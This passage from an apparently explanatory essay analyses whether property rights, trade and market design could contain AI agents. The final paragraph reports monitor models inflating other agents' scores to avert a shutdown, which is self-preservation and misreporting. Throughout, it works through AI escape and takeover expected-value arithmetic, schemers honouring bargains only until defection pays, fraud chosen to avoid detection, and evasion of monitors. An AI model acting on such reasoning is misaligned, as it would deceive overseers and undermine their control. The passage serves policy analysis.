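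Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results make the mechanism plausible, but they come from groups of humans, where neither group could do the other's work at a fraction of the cost.

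### What the AIs have to want

The argument allows for very strange goals, such as Salib and Goldstein's example of an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. The AI doesn't need to be conscious or selfish. Kolt doubts that AI agents have any self-interest that a bonus could appeal to, but an AI with an impersonal goal such as finding primes still wants chips and electricity.

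Markets and law can contain an AI only if it wants something that resources can buy and keeps wanting more of it. It must also look far enough ahead for the gains from future trade to outweigh those from a quick seizure, and the attack itself must not be its goal.

The effect of rights would therefore depend heavily on which of the motives from earlier sections an AI has. An AI without goals gains nothing from owning property, so only its owner's incentives matter. An AI that wants a high score on its current task doesn't care what it could buy next year. An AI worker that wants lasting pay fits the model well. So does a schemer with a distant goal, because it is patient and can use almost any resource. This is a problem for the proposal, because a schemer would keep the bargain only until it expected to do better by breaking it.

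Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player, reasoning that copies with identical goals might coordinate well enough to act as one. If the copies were rivals, some might attack while others traded. Humans would find it harder to know whom to trust, but they might also gain allies, because the trading copies would lose their business in a war.

### Barnett on trade with AIs that have different values

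Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, reaches a similar conclusion less formally. Much safety research aims to keep untrustworthy AIs from gaining independence. Barnett worries that this gives these AIs a reason to hide their goals and try to escape. If the law let them pursue their goals openly, he argues, they could negotiate with people instead of deceiving them, and both sides would gain from trade.

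An AI that wants paperclips might have a 10% chance of escaping with resources worth 100 to it. If it has no legal way to get paperclips, trying to escape is worth an expected 10, so it will try. If it can earn resources worth 15 by lawful work, and would lose them by trying to escape, it will stay and work. Humans don't have to want paperclips themselves, as long as they want what the AI produces.

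But an AI with a lawful income can still profit from fraud. If a fraud would gain 4 and carries a 20% chance of losing the income of 15, the expected loss is only 3. Ownership makes honesty more attractive, but some crimes remain profitable, and the AI will look for those that are hardest to detect. Barnett's proposal therefore needs good policing as well as generous rights, which brings back the question that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky.

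### Agents too strong to need the bargain

Salib and Goldstein accept that a far stronger AI might take what it wants. They expect rights to make no difference to an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trade. But they think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to meet both conditions.

Part of their reasoning is that war wastes resources. If a war destroys 20% of them and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect to end up with 40% of the original total. Both would prefer a peaceful division that gives each more than that. The first row below is their example, and the others extend it with invented numbers.

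| AIs' chance of winning | Resources that war destroys | What AIs expect from war | What a peaceful deal could leave for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% to 60% |
| 95% | 2% | 93.1% | 4.9% to 6.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% to 0.2% |

Every row has a deal that both sides prefer to war. But as the AIs grow stronger, the terms get closer to human surrender. Peace would then be weak evidence that people were living well.

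The other part concerns the benefits of trade, which depend on what limits the AIs' growth. Suppose a robot needs 10 hours of chip time and 5 units of electricity to repair a server, while a person needs no chip time but 50 units of electricity to live and work that day. If chips are scarce and electricity is plentiful, the AI gains by hiring the person. If electricity is scarce instead, the AI does better by using the robot, and it has a reason to take the electricity people live on. Salib and Goldstein hope that powerful AIs would end such shortages, for instance by developing fusion power. But the AIs may also end the shortage of chips, which would remove their reason to hire people.

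Giving an AI rights could make it dangerous if it used its earnings to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein answer that without rights, war with an AI of roughly human ability is practically certain, so rights would at worst delay it. They concede that delay would be harmful if the AI used the time to become unbeatable. Their answer also depends on the first table being right. If such an AI would not have attacked without rights, granting it property could create a new danger.

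To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. AIs would not be allowed to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence, and they might have to keep records of how they used their computing power. These duties could be enforced because an AI with property has something to lose, unlike one that already expects to be deleted. People could also make sure that AIs would lose a lot by starting a war. Even an off switch that works only some of the time would help, and so would a system that cripples the production of advanced chips if AIs attack.

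Hanson's reply that ems would spare human property to protect their own could apply to other AIs too. An AI that expects more capable successors has a particular reason to support laws that protect the weak. But people have often taken one group's property while respecting everyone else's. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants who had lent them money couldn't recover it, and became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general. This damaged trade but didn't stop the Inquisition.

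### Reputation without a lasting identity

Most market disputes never reach a court, because traders behave well to protect their reputations. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) examines what happens when an AI agent can abandon its name and start again under a new one.

In their model, an agent's reputation consists of how good its ratings are and how long a record supports them, and both bring in business. In every period, the agent either works honestly or takes what its clients have entrusted to it and restarts from a worse position. A good reputation gives the agent a reason to stay honest, but it also increases the temptation to steal, because clients trust a well-regarded agent with larger sums.

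Suppose good standing is worth 10 a period, and the agent values each period at 0.9 times the one before. If cheating destroys its standing for ever, starting from the next period, it loses

9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 90

and it will turn down a chance to steal 50. Now suppose a new identity costs 5 and restores the agent's standing after two periods. Cheating then costs only

5 + 9 + 8.1 = 22.1

so stealing 50 leaves the agent about 28 better off.

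| Periods before standing returns | Cost of cheating | Does stealing 50 pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.1 | Yes |
| 6 | 47.2 | Yes |
| 7 | 52.0 | No |
| Never, with no new identity | 90 | No |

Clients could slow recovery by giving newcomers little work, but this would also hurt honest newcomers. They could also demand a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. In the two-period case, a deposit of about 34 would be enough. Tying up that money would cost an honest agent about 3.4 a period, a third of what its good standing is worth. Gatta and colleagues find more generally that deposits discourage cheating but make honest work more expensive, which can also affect an honest agent's effort.

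If identities are easy to create, one owner can also run many agents that give each other good reviews. This is already a practical problem, because ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, provides public registers of agents' identities and reputations but lets an agent join without proving who runs it.

Even a permanent name won't discipline every agent, because a copy that wants only a high score on its current task doesn't care about its future reputation. The penalty therefore has to fall on an owner who does care.

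### DeepMind's proposals for agent markets

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, discuss how to design markets where AI agents trade with each other. They call a set of such markets a "sandbox economy", and describe it as permeable if events inside it can easily affect the ordinary economy. They expect a large and highly permeable one to emerge by accident unless people intervene. Automated trading helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices in the "flash crash" of 2010, and a similar crash among AI agents could spread to the rest of the economy. A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, might limit the damage.

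To make agent markets fairer, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user's agent the same budget to bid for shared resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed that a division is fair if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. They acknowledge, though, that equal budgets don't produce equal bargaining power. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Claude agents traded belongings for 69 employees. The same broken folding bicycle sold for $38 when a weaker model represented the seller and $65 when a stronger one did. People with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage and rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger agent rated theirs.

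Several of the proposals concern identity. A marketplace could sign tamper-proof certificates of an agent's past work, and a "proof of personhood" could prevent one person from posing as a thousand. But Tomašev and colleagues also suggest disposable identities for temporary agents, and privacy tools that make an agent's transactions hard to link. Both could weaken reputation in the way Gatta and colleagues describe, unless the agent has to prove its standing each time or leave a deposit.

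For enforcement, they propose three levels of oversight. AI monitors would watch every transaction, automated systems would freeze suspicious accounts, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. They also want the law to treat a group of coordinated agents as a single responsible body, much like a company. They further propose "mission economies", which would pay agents to work towards public goals such as limiting climate change.

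Which of these measures would work depends on what the agents want.

| Measure | Agent with no goals of its own | Agent that wants lasting pay | Agent that wants reward on its current task | Schemer with a distant goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | Helps if its instructions match the user's wishes | It may accept bribes from sellers | It bids for whatever scores well | It may divert the budget |
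| Certificates, fines and deposits | They influence the owner | Work if cheating costs more than it gains | Work only if the penalty affects the score | Work until it can do without the market |
| Pay for public missions | Influences the owner | Works if the results are easy to check | Encourages faking the results | It cooperates while that is useful |
| Freezing accounts and limiting exchange | Stops mistakes from spreading | Works if monitors notice the cheating | Works if monitors notice in time | Works until it can evade the monitors |

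Freezing an account is the measure that depends least on an agent's motives, because an agent can't spend money it can't access. But it does depend on the monitors' motives, and AI monitors might be lenient. When Potter and colleagues had models check other agents' work, the models sometimes inflated scores to prevent a shutdown. Freezing also depends on how far the monitors' authority extends. Baronchelli expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. An agent that loses its account on one platform could then open another elsewhere.
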